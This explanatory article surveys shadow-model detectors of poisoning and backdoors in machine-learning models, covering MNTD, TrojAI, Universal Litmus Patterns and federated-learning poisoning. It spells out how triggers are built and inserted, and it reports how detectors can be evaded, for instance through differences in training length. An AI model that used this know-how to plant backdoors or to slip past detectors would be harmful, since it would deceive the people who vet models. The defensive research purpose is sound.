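# Training detectors of poisoning and backdoors on shadow models built from public or synthetic data

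## Poisoning, backdoors and the idea of a shadow model

Shadow-model detection tests whether someone has tampered with a machine-learning model, called the target model. The defender trains many small shadow models, corrupting some of them on purpose, and then trains a classifier to tell the corrupted ones from the clean ones. This classifier, called a meta-classifier because its inputs are features of other models, can then score a target model whose history is unknown. Defenders create corrupted models themselves because they almost never have a collection of real attacked models to learn from. The data for training the shadow models, called source data, can be public or machine-generated, so the defender does not need the target's private training data.

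### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data or, when several parties train a model together, through the updates they send. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker only wants to make the model worse, and can do so with enough wrong labels or with garbage updates. The model's owner will see its accuracy drop when testing it on examples held back from training.

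A backdoor (a "Trojan" in many papers) is harder to notice because it changes a model's behaviour only on inputs carrying a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. The standard example is a traffic sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to copies of training images, labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the altered and original images. The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered images. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoor produces the attacker's output. When the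 researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network labelled the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The averages slightly understate the attack's effect on clean inputs. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a careful tester might notice. But the tester would need a network trained on clean data for comparison, which someone who outsourced the training or downloaded the model doesn't have. Gu and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier one on jointly trained models, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify one whole class 99% of the time. That attack had no trigger to limit the errors to certain inputs, so an ordinary validation test would probably have exposed it.

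### What a defender can inspect

"Detecting poisoning" covers several different tasks, and success at one is not evidence of success at another. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) separates detectors by what they inspect. An input-level detector runs alongside a model in use and checks whether the current input will trigger a backdoor. A dataset-level detector searches a training set for poisoned examples. A model-level detector judges whether a finished model contains a backdoor, without access to any triggered input.

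Someone who downloads a model usually gets no training set to search. Some attackers also tamper with the finished model rather than the original training set. An input-level check must be running and work when the trigger arrives. Much of the effort has therefore gone into judging the model itself. In federated learning, defenders can also inspect the update that a single participant sends to a shared model.

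### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning with phones in mind. Photos and typed text are useful for training, but people type passwords and private messages, and uploading all of it to a data centre is a bad idea. In their scheme the participants (clients) keep their data and a server coordinates. One round has three steps:

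1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, wₜ.
2. Each chosen client k trains the model on its own nₖ examples and sends back its version, vₖ. The difference uₖ = vₖ − wₜ is the client update.
3. The server averages the versions, giving more weight to clients with more examples: wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) vₖ, where n is the total number of examples across the chosen clients.

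Federated learning is designed to keep data on the client, so the server cannot inspect them. A malicious client can therefore train on poisoned examples, or skip training and choose uₖ directly. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) calls these data poisoning and model poisoning. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a client can also dominate the average by inflating its count nₖ. An attacker may not need many clients. In one experiment the survey reviews, 4% of clients flipped labels in their local data, which cut the shared model's recall on the attacked class by 10% on a benchmark of clothing images.

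Honest clients' data are non-IID, meaning that the distribution differs from client to client, which makes poisoned updates harder to detect. A phone whose owner writes in two languages may send an update unlike most of the others, and so may a poisoned phone. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that methods that discard updates far from the median can exclude unusual but honest users. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), attackers can also exploit the differences between clients' data.

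Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, hides even the individual client updates from the server, which learns only their combination. This protects privacy, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *SAFELearning* that it also makes backdooring easier, since most methods for spotting anomalous updates need to read them unencrypted.

### Shadow models began as a privacy attack

The defence borrows its main method from attacks that extract private information from models. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) inferred unpublished facts about a classifier's training set. They built many training sets, some with a chosen property and some without, and trained one classifier on each. They then turned every classifier into feature vectors and trained a decision tree to predict the property from those vectors. The attack revealed the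 accents of the speakers in a speech recogniser's training data, and whether a certain type of traffic was present in the training data of a network-traffic classifier. It assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and has full access to the trained classifier.

Researchers now call this property inference. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) reports that the original approach worked poorly on deep networks, so Ganju and colleagues concentrated on how to extract features. The survey also describes work by Melis and colleagues, who inferred properties of a participant's data from the gradient updates in collaborative training. A server that screened clients for poisoning would do something similar.

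The name "shadow model" comes from Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They addressed a narrower question, whether a particular record belonged to a model's training set. They trained shadow models to imitate the target, then queried each one with records it had trained on and records it had not. They labelled the outputs "in" or "out" and used them to train an attack model. Models tend to behave differently on records they were trained on, and the attack model learns to detect that difference. It needs only the target's outputs, not its weights.

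Shokri and colleagues also tried three ways of getting data for the shadow models without a clean sample of real data. In model-based synthesis, the attacker starts from a random record and repeatedly changes its features, accepting changes that raise the target model's confidence in a chosen class, until the confidence is high enough to keep the record. In statistics-based synthesis, the attacker draws each feature independently from its known overall frequency. The third source was noisy real data, which they simulated by replacing 10% or 20% of the features with random values. The results below are for models trained on Google's prediction service. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really were members (guessing gives 0.5), and recall is the share of members that the attack found.

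| Task | Data for the shadow models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | Real | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Shopping records | Synthetic, from the target model | 0.896 | 0.526 |
| Shopping records | Synthetic, from feature statistics | 0.795 | 0.991 |
| Location records | Real | 0.678 | 0.98 |
| Location records | Real with 10% noise | 0.666 | 0.99 |
| Location records | Real with 20% noise | 0.613 | 1.00 |

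Invented data worked surprisingly well here, although the model-based version missed nearly half the members. It also failed on a few rare classes, where precision fell below 0.1 because the target had seen too few examples to guide the search. The records were simple, with 600 yes-or-no features in the shopping data, and Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may not work at all for high-resolution images. The idea that shadow models can be useful without the target's own training data also applies to poisoning, but these figures don't, because poisoning leaves different traces from membership.

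### Turning the tool around

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that both kinds of attack are weaker in practice than the literature suggests. It objects that property inference recovers only general facts about a training set, which rarely expose any individual. This limitation doesn't matter to a defender looking for poisoning, because the presence of a backdoor is a general fact about a model. The defender can therefore keep the method and change the property, building training sets with and without a trigger instead of with and without accented speech.

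Xu and colleagues, whose own detector is one instance of the approach, set out the general recipe in symbols:

1. Train m shadow models f₁, …, fₘ and give each a label bᵢ, with bᵢ = 1 if the model is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. This yields the pairs (fᵢ, bᵢ).
2. Choose a feature function F that turns a model into a list of numbers.
3. Train a meta-classifier g on the pairs (F(fᵢ), bᵢ), so that g(F(fᵢ)) comes out high for poisoned models and low for clean ones.
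4. Compute the score s = g(F(f_target)) for the target model.

F might return the model's weights or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, but the results must be comparable between the shadow models and the target. Comparing raw weights normally requires the models to share an architecture, while comparing outputs requires them to accept the same inputs and choose among the same classes. To screen a federated client, the defender applies F to the client's update uₖ instead of to a model.

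Each shadow model counts as one training example for g, however many images it was trained on, so the method can take a lot of computation. Ateniese and colleagues knew which property they were looking for, but a defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, the intended output or how the poison got in. The poisoned shadow models therefore have to stand in for attacks that nobody has described. The transfer gap is the accuracy lost when real attacks affect models differently from the simulated ones, or when clean target models differ from clean shadow models for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

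### AUC and the missing threshold

Studies of these detectors usually report AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

To use a detector, a defender has to choose a threshold and reject every model that scores above it. AUC doesn't help with that choice because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that clean shadow models score between 0.1 and 0.3 and poisoned ones between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. Now suppose that real models come from a different training pipeline, and that the clean ones score between 0.70 and 0.80 and the poisoned ones between 0.85 and 0.95. The AUC is still 1, but the old threshold rejects every model. A defender with enough trusted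 clean models could reset the threshold to limit false alarms. But estimating how many real attacks the new threshold would miss requires examples of real attacks, which the defender doesn't have.

Choosing a threshold is even harder when poisoned models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models are poisoned, a threshold that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones will flag about 59 models, of which roughly 50 are clean.

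### Downloaded models and federated clients

The method can be used to vet a model before deployment. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, says that organisations usually take models from vendors or open repositories and often cannot see the training data. Adapting a downloaded model to a new task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network on Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. When the original network had no backdoor, the same trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

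Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that running the programme's detectors on models from public repositories has found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Repositories have hosted malicious models, but those ran harmful code and did not rely on triggers. The lack of known trigger attacks is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that nobody can test a detector on a good sample of real ones. The case for vetting models in 2026 rests more on how much now depends on borrowed models than on a record of harm.

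The other use is screening federated clients. Federated learning is in production. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system for its Android keyboard and cites an Apple system and projects among hospitals and banks. The danger of poisoning probably varies between these settings. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* argues that organisations are harder to compromise than phones, and it cites experiments in which poisoning had only a minor effect when the clients were organisations.

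Google's newer design also changes what a detector would screen, because phones now upload encrypted training data. Secure hardware on the server decrypts the data only for programs that Google has listed in a public log. The operator sees the released results but no individual client's contribution, so a poisoning detector would presumably have to be part of a listed program. Systems that rely on cryptography instead have a related problem. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) explains that many defences against poisoning involve sorting, thresholding or clustering, which are hard to carry out on values that must stay hidden.

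The secrecy matters because a server that can run a meta-classifier on each client's update to detect poisoning could train another to detect whether the phone's owner has an illness. Domingo-Ferrer plays down property inference but makes an exception for federated learning, because the data on one phone may describe one person, and a property of the data is then a property of the owner.

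## Building the set of clean and poisoned shadow models

A meta-classifier learns from whatever differs between its clean and poisoned shadow models. If the trigger is a white square in every poisoned model, the meta-classifier may learn to detect only white squares. If the poisoned models were also trained for longer, it may learn to detect longer training. Most of the work in building the set is deciding what should differ between the two groups and what should vary within both.

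The reference recipe comes from meta neural Trojan detection (MNTD), a detector that Xu and colleagues released in 2019 and published at a security conference in 2021. Its networks are tiny by 2026 standards, but the procedure is easy to follow and its weaknesses are well documented.

### Drawing a random attack for each poisoned model

The defender builds the clean half of the set by repeatedly training the same network on the same clean data, changing only the random starting weights.

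The poisoned half requires a guess about what attackers do. A defender could avoid guessing by training on clean models alone and flagging anything that looks unusual. Xu and colleagues tried this, and it worked almost perfectly on some tasks and no better than chance on others. Their alternative, jumbo learning, draws a random attack for each poisoned model, so that the set as a whole covers a wide range of attacks. One formula describes them all. It turns a clean input x into a triggered input x′, whose label becomes yₜ:

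x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

- The mask m is 1 at the positions the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, so it fixes the trigger's shape and place.
- The pattern t holds the trigger's own values, such as pixel brightnesses.
- The transparency α is the share of the original input that shows through the trigger.
- The label yₜ is the answer the attacker wants.

Suppose a dark pixel has brightness x = 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Outside the mask, m = 0 and the pixel stays at 0.2. Inside the mask, with a white pattern (t = 1) and α = 0.9, the pixel becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, a change that few people would notice. With α = 0, the trigger is opaque and the pixel turns white.

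A fifth quantity, the poisoning share p, sets how many triggered examples go into the training data. To make one poisoned shadow model, the defender:

1. draws m, t, α, yₜ and p at random;
2. picks a share p of the clean training examples at random;
3. applies the formula to copies of them and adds the copies, labelled yₜ, to the clean data;
4. trains a network on the result and labels that network "poisoned".

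The original examples stay in the training set alongside their poisoned copies, so p is higher than the poisoned fraction of the final set. Xu and colleagues used values of p from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.5, a third of the final training set carries the trigger.

For images, they mixed three kinds of trigger. The target models in their main test, which simulated real attacks, contained only two of the three.

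| | Small opaque patch | Small see-through patch | Blend over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2×2 to 5×5 pixels | 2×2 to 5×5 pixels | Full image |
| Transparency α | 0 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Expected share of poisoned shadow models | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Share of poisoned target models | 50% | None | 50% |

So most of the simulated attacks were of a kind that the test attacker never used. They also excluded from the shadow set any exact setting that appeared in a target model. Even so, the shadow attacks and the test attacks came from the same formula and overlapping ranges, which makes this a friendly test. (The tests on attacks from outside the formula belong with the transfer gap, later on.)

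The same formula works for other data if the mask changes. The trigger lasted 0.05 to 0.2 seconds in recordings of spoken commands and one to five hours in household electricity records. Words can't be blended, so in film reviews the trigger was a random phrase of one or two words.

### Can weak models teach anything?

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned shadow models for each task, plus 256 of each for validation. They gave the defender only 2% of the benchmark's training data and the attacker 50%, so the shadow models performed poorly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the defender had 1,000 images and the attacker had 25,000.

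| Task | Clean shadow models | Clean target models |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 39.3% | 61.3% |
| Spoken commands | 66.0% | 83.4% |
| Electricity records (AUC) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Film reviews | 72.6% | 74.7% |

Shadow models can be useful for training a meta-classifier even if they perform their own task badly. The poisoned ones only need to differ from the clean ones in roughly the way that poisoned targets differ from clean targets, and a backdoor is much easier to learn than the task itself because the trigger looks much the same every time. For *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) re-ran the published code and found that the poisoned CIFAR-10 shadow models had an average attack success rate of 82%, though they classified only 38% of clean images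 correctly. The clean shadow models classified 39% correctly, so poor accuracy could not be used to tell the two groups apart.

This argument has limits. With an average of 82%, the backdoor may hardly work in some shadow models, and the published algorithm keeps every model it trains, so some models labelled "poisoned" may contain little for a detector to find. The target models were also weak. Their 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below what a fully trained network achieves (Qiu and colleagues got 95% from larger ones). The experiment therefore shows that a detector trained on weak models can work on somewhat stronger ones, but not whether it would work on a model that someone would want to download.

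### What the set costs

On one consumer graphics card (an Nvidia RTX 2080), each shadow model for handwritten digits took about 12 seconds to train, and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. The total is 4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds, or nearly 14 hours. The published figure leaves out the validation models, which add about 1.7 hours. Checking a target model then takes 2.6 milliseconds.

Whether building a shadow set saves time depends on how many models the defender has to check. Neural Cleanse, a detector that needs no shadow models because it searches each target for a small trigger, took 57 seconds per model in the same comparison. The shadow set saves time overall only after about 860 models. A marketplace that vets uploads could reach that number if the uploads all do the same task, since a new task requires a new shadow set, but a company checking one model would not.

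Qiu and colleagues make a sharper objection. They can train a ResNet-50, a much larger image network, well in about an hour, so a user with 14 hours of computing available could train the model themselves and would not need to trust anyone. This is right for users who have the training data, but MNTD assumes a defender who has only a small fraction of it and could not train a good model even with more computing.

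The obvious way to save computation is to train fewer shadow models. Xu and colleagues report good detection with 128 clean and 128 poisoned models on both digits and photographs, and detection improved further as the set grew. At 12 seconds each, those 256 models take about 51 minutes to train. For the harder task of telling dogs from cats in larger photographs, they trained only 32 clean and 32 poisoned models of each architecture, and had to raise the defender's share of the data from 2% to 10% because the networks were harder to train.

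### How the TrojAI programme built its sets

The largest public collection of deliberately poisoned models comes from TrojAI, the US programme whose final report the previous section drew on. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran it as a series of competitions. In each detection round, the organisers released a set of labelled models for teams to learn from and kept others back for testing. Competitors could use the released models as a shadow set without having to make them.

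The tools were also public. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes software that works in two stages. The first creates data by transforming an object, such as a sign, and merging it with a trigger. The second trains as many models as the user requests from one configuration file. The software then measures each model's performance on clean test examples, triggered ones, and clean examples from the classes that the attack targeted. These measurements matter because poisoned data doesn't reliably produce a backdoor. When Karra and colleagues trained a large set of digit classifiers, the type of trigger, the training batch size and the share of poisoned data all affected whether training produced a backdoor.

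By the end of the programme, Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in the reference sets, about half of them poisoned. Another 28,235 were left over, either because they missed the accuracy requirements or because the organisers had made more than they needed. The early image rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto photographs of streets. Far more varied from model to model than in MNTD:

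- The trigger could be a coloured polygon or a photo filter applied to the whole image, and one model could contain up to four triggers.
- Some triggers worked on every class and others on only one. Some worked only in a certain part of the image, or only in a certain colour.
- The network architecture, the number of classes and the amount of simulated fog and rain also changed.

The organisers took two precautions that MNTD lacks. They often put triggers on images where the triggers were meant to have no effect and kept the correct label, so that a model had to learn the attacker's exact rule instead of reacting to any polygon. They also required high accuracy and trained models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a clean network. A detector that finds a small patch causing a wrong answer may have found a backdoor, an adversarial example or an ordinary mistake.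 Even so, false alarms from ordinary mistakes remained a problem for competitors throughout.

Shadow models this realistic take a long time to train. Reese and colleagues put the training time of a simple image model at 5 to 10 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, training a set as large as MNTD's would take one processor between two and five years, and even the reduced set of 256 models would take between 53 and 107 days.

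No practical set of shadow models can cover all the possibilities. In the image round of February 2021, the analysts counted about 900 million possible combinations of the settings they had selected as relevant and controllable. They analysed around 300 models, or 0.00003% of the combinations. Jumbo learning draws from continuous ranges, so its coverage is effectively zero, but a detector can still learn from it if similar attacks leave similar traces. Sampling the settings unevenly does more harm than low coverage. Fog and rain were unevenly distributed in the February 2021 round, and the analysts could not tell whether heavy weather made backdoors harder to detect. They controlled both in a later round.

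A small, balanced set can answer narrower questions. *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* (2022) reused the TrojAI software to train 108 models, with three random seeds for each combination of four datasets, three architectures and three conditions (clean, polygon trigger or filter trigger). A clean model and a poisoned one in this set can differ only in the trigger and its effects, whereas in the TrojAI rounds every model had its own training data, so a difference between two models could have many causes.

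TrojAI gave competitors fewer example models over the years. It released 1,104 models for training in the August 2020 image round, 288 in the September 2022 image round, and 12 in an April 2024 round on large language models. The organisers wanted detectors that would work with little calibration because they expected real defenders to have few labelled models.

### Ten fixed triggers or thousands of random ones

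For *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) designed 20 small triggers by hand. They used ten to make poisoned models for training the detector and kept the other ten for testing. For each of four image benchmarks, they trained about 2,000 networks, half of them poisoned. The networks' accuracy was close to the best of the time, and the backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Each backdoor made a network misclassify triggered inputs from one class as one other class. Handwritten digits have 90 such pairs of classes, and they trained ten models for each pair, for a total of 900 poisoned models.

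MNTD covered a wide range of triggers with weak models, while Kolouri and colleagues trained better models but used only 20 triggers. They held back ten of these to guard against a detector that had memorised the other ten, but all 20 came from the same designers and were patches of the same size for a given benchmark. Success on the held-out ten is therefore evidence that the detector can handle new patterns within one family of attacks, but not that it can detect a different kind of trigger, such as a photo filter. The share of poisoned images mattered less than one might expect. When Kolouri and colleagues repeated the digits experiment with progressively weaker poisoning, down to one poisoned image per hundred clean ones, detection stayed above 95%.

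The two sets also differ in which rule the backdoor follows. Jumbo learning, as published, uses triggers that work on every class and always produce the same answer, while Kolouri and colleagues' triggers work on only one class. TrojAI's sets include both kinds of trigger. Xu and colleagues point out that a defender can add new kinds of attack to the sampling when they become known, but this only helps against attacks that somebody has already described.

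A second restriction is the range of architectures. According to *Odyssey* (2020), the public part of Kolouri and colleagues' collection has a single architecture. Kolouri and colleagues tried to imitate variety with little computation by randomly switching off parts of the shadow networks while training the detector. *Odyssey* instead built 3,460 models, with four architectures for each benchmark, and discarded poisoned models whose accuracy was not close to that of clean ones (within about 2%, for example). Even with more variety, detectors can perform unevenly across architectures. In TrojAI's September 2022 round, one team's detectors judged 95% of ResNet-50 models correctly but only 67% of models with MobileNet v2, a smaller network. But in the February 2021 round, architecture had almost no effect on the best detectors.

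Training length turned out to be the most damaging of the three. The MNTD code trains shadow models for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on the defender's 2% of the data, and targets for 4 epochs on the attacker's 50%, both in batches of 100 examples. For CIFAR-10, both schedules give a clean model exactly 1,000 weight updates, despite the different amounts of data.

Qiu and colleagues broke this match by training the clean target models for 8 epochs while keeping the poisoned ones at 4, with nothing else changed. On CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, the AUC fell from 0.96 to about 0.5. Smaller batches, which also mean more updates, lowered it too. They attribute this to the meta-classifier giving high scores to models that have finished learning something. A backdoor is quick to learn, so in a set of half-trained models the poisoned ones score higher. A clean model that has trained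 for longer also scores high and therefore looks poisoned.

Jumbo learning may have added to the problem because it adds triggered copies to the data, which gives a poisoned model up to 50% more updates than a clean one over the same number of epochs. The test is harsh, since it lengthened training only for the clean targets, but a defender can't control how long a stranger trained a clean model. When Qiu and colleagues trained both groups to convergence, using a different architecture, the AUC was 0.43. With only 40 models, that is hard to tell from guessing, and the change of architecture may partly explain the result.

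The natural remedy is to vary training length among both clean and poisoned models, so that it no longer predicts the label. TrojAI's models varied in this way, but in the February 2021 round the number of epochs still shifted the best detectors' accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, and the models that had converged fastest were the hardest to classify.

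## Detectors that look at a model's answers

Once the defender has clean and poisoned shadow models, they must choose which features of each model to give the meta-classifier. One option is to run each model on a few chosen inputs and record its outputs. This works even if the target is an online service that returns predictions but not weights. But a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, and the defender doesn't know the trigger, so most of the work goes into finding inputs on which poisoned and clean models differ.

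### From ten queries to one score

MNTD, the source of the reference recipe for shadow models, works with k inputs x₁, …, xₖ, which Xu and colleagues call queries. The defender runs a model f on each query and joins the outputs into one long list:

F(f) = [f(x₁) ‖ f(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f(xₖ)]

Each f(xⱼ) contains one number per class, the model's confidence that the input belongs to that class. Ten queries to a ten-class model therefore produce 100 numbers, whatever the size of the model.

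The meta-classifier is a small neural network with two fully connected layers. It turns the 100 numbers into a single score, and training adjusts its weights θ to minimise the binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no questions. If p is the probability that the meta-classifier gives to "poisoned", and b is the true label (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), the loss for one shadow model is

L = −b·log p − (1 − b)·log(1 − p)

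For a poisoned model, p = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and p = 0.1 gives about 2.3, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good answers.

### Choosing the queries

The simplest queries are random noise. The defender draws ten noise inputs, computes F once for every shadow model, and trains only the meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues got fair results this way, but poisoned and clean models respond alike to most inputs, so many random queries reveal little. Their improvement, query tuning, trains the queries along with the meta-classifier. It looks for the set of queries X and the weights θ that together minimise the total loss over all the shadow models:

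1. Fill each query with random noise.
2. Run the shadow models on the queries and pass their outputs to the meta-classifier.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of each query, and to each weight in θ, would change the loss.
4. Change the pixels and weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 2.

In step 3, gradients of the loss pass back through the meta-classifier and then the shadow models to the queries. This requires full access to the shadow models, which the defender has from training them. The tuning doesn't use the target. To test the target, the defender sends it the ten finished queries and reads the answers, which requires only black-box access.

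"Black box" is used narrowly here, because the target must return a probability for every class. A service that returned only its top answer would not supply the 100 numbers. Text models require even more access. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Xu and colleagues instead tuned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The defender then needs access to the target's embedding layer to feed those embeddings in directly.

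Without query tuning, MNTD's AUC fell by up to 30%. On handwritten digits, the tuned queries contained small local patterns. Xu and colleagues suspect these patterns appeared because most of the poisoned shadow models had small triggers. If so, the queries are fitted to the attacks in the shadow set and may not expose a very different attack equally well.

Kolouri and colleagues published nearly the same idea in the same year. Their Universal Litmus Patterns are one, five or ten images tuned together with a single-layer classifier. The classifier takes logits as input, which are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the patterns smooth. For each task, they trained a set of networks, tuned the patterns on 800 to 1,000 of them, and tested the patterns on the rest.

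They also trained the same classifier on the networks' responses to random noise images, which isolates the effect of tuning. The table gives the AUC for each version and for a variant of Neural Cleanse, which searches each model for a small trigger.

| Task and type of network | 10 noise images | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns | Neural Cleanse variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (VGG-like) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
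| CIFAR-10 photographs (VGG-like) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| German traffic signs (VGG-like) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| German traffic signs (ResNet-like) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Not run |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs (ResNet-like) | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | Not run |

Noise was good enough for digits, where a single noise image scored 0.94, but it was close to guessing on everything else. The first five patterns gave most of the benefit. Xu and colleagues also used ten queries and report that the exact number made little difference.

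Reading outputs is also fast. Checking one traffic-sign network took about 20 milliseconds with the patterns and 30 minutes with the Neural Cleanse variant, which has to search every pair of classes. Kolouri and colleagues gave the variant the size of the trigger, which a real defender would not know.

Their intuition, which they did not test directly, is that each pattern becomes a collection of many possible triggers, so a network with any similar trigger is likely to react to it. One experiment offers some support. Patterns tuned on networks with 7×7 triggers detected 5×5 triggers with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse test gave 0.80. The patterns evidently don't depend on one exact trigger size, but these scores are lower than the 0.88 and 0.96 that five patterns achieved on traffic signs when the sizes matched.

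### MNTD against four other detectors

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on nine combinations of task and attack. On each of four tasks, they used an opaque patch and a faint blended trigger. On the fifth, film reviews, they used only an inserted phrase, the text equivalent of the patch. They trained 256 poisoned target models for each attack and 256 clean ones for each task. MNTD's average AUC was 0.97. The scores of 1.00 in the table are slightly lower values rounded to two decimals. A score of "≤0.50" means no better than guessing.

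| Task and trigger | MNTD | MNTD, clean models only | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Digits, blended | 1.00 | ≤0.50 | 0.90 | 0.79 | ≤0.50 | 0.66 |
| Photographs, patch | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, blended | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
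| Spoken commands, patch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 | ≤0.50 | 0.90 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.83 | ≤0.50 | 0.86 |
| Electricity records, patch | 0.98 | 0.94 | Not applicable | 0.56 | 0.57 | ≤0.50 |
| Electricity records, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not applicable | 0.93 | ≤0.50 | ≤0.50 |
| Film reviews, phrase | 0.89 | ≤0.50 | Not applicable | 0.88 | 0.96 | Not applicable |

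MNTD has the best score in eight of the nine rows, but most of these comparisons are uneven. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search a training set for poisoned examples, and STRIP checks individual inputs while a model is running. Xu and colleagues had to convert them into model-level detectors, for example by averaging their scores over the training data, and they acknowledge it would be unfair to conclude that the original methods don't work. Spectral Signatures did better than MNTD on film reviews, but Spectral Signatures needs the target model's training data.

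Of the four, only Neural Cleanse was designed to judge whole models. It can't handle the electricity and film tasks because it compares classes and needs at least three. That leaves six fair comparisons, and MNTD did better in all of them, narrowly on spoken commands and by a wide margin on photographs.

### Can clean models do the job alone?

The column for clean models only shows what happens when the defender skips the poisoned half of the shadow set. In this one-class version, the meta-classifier gives each clean shadow model a score sᵢ, and training looks for a threshold ρ that is as high as possible while most clean models stay above it:

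minimise ½‖θ‖² + (1/ν)·(1/m)·Σᵢ max(0, ρ − sᵢ) − ρ

The first term keeps the meta-classifier's weights small. The middle term penalises each of the m clean models by the amount its score falls below the threshold ρ, with ν controlling how heavily, and the last term favours a high threshold. The defender tunes the queries at the same time, then flags any target that scores below ρ as unlike the clean models.

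This worked almost perfectly for blended triggers in electricity records and fairly well for spoken commands. It was mediocre on photographs and no better than guessing on film reviews and blended digits. Xu and colleagues don't explain the failures. One likely reason is that the queries are optimized only to make clean models look alike, so they may not make poisoned models look different. The form of the queries is consistent with this explanation, since on digits the one-class version produced large, digit-like shapes instead of small local patterns.

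A detector can sometimes be trained without poisoned models. But a defender who has only clean models can't tell whether the resulting detector is near-perfect or useless. Testing it requires poisoned models, and a defender who makes those may as well use some of them for training.

### Teaching the target a second task

In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a sign of backdoors that doesn't have to resemble the trigger. Their detector, BPROM, measures how a model behaves when it is adapted to a different task.

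The adaptation method, visual prompting, changes the model's inputs but not its weights. Suppose a model classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and the defender wants it to classify images from another dataset. The defender shrinks each new image, surrounds it with a border of coloured noise that is the same for every image, and adjusts the noise until the model's ten outputs match the new labels as well as possible.

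The reasoning behind the signal is geometric. A classifier represents each input as a point in an internal feature space and divides that space into regions, one per class. In an ordinary model, each region borders only some of the others. A backdoor trigger has to move inputs from any class into the attacker's chosen class, so that class's region ends up bordering all the others. Huang and colleagues argue that this distortion makes it harder to match the model's regions to the classes of a clean second dataset. They call the mismatch class subspace inconsistency and expect it to lower the model's accuracy on the second task.

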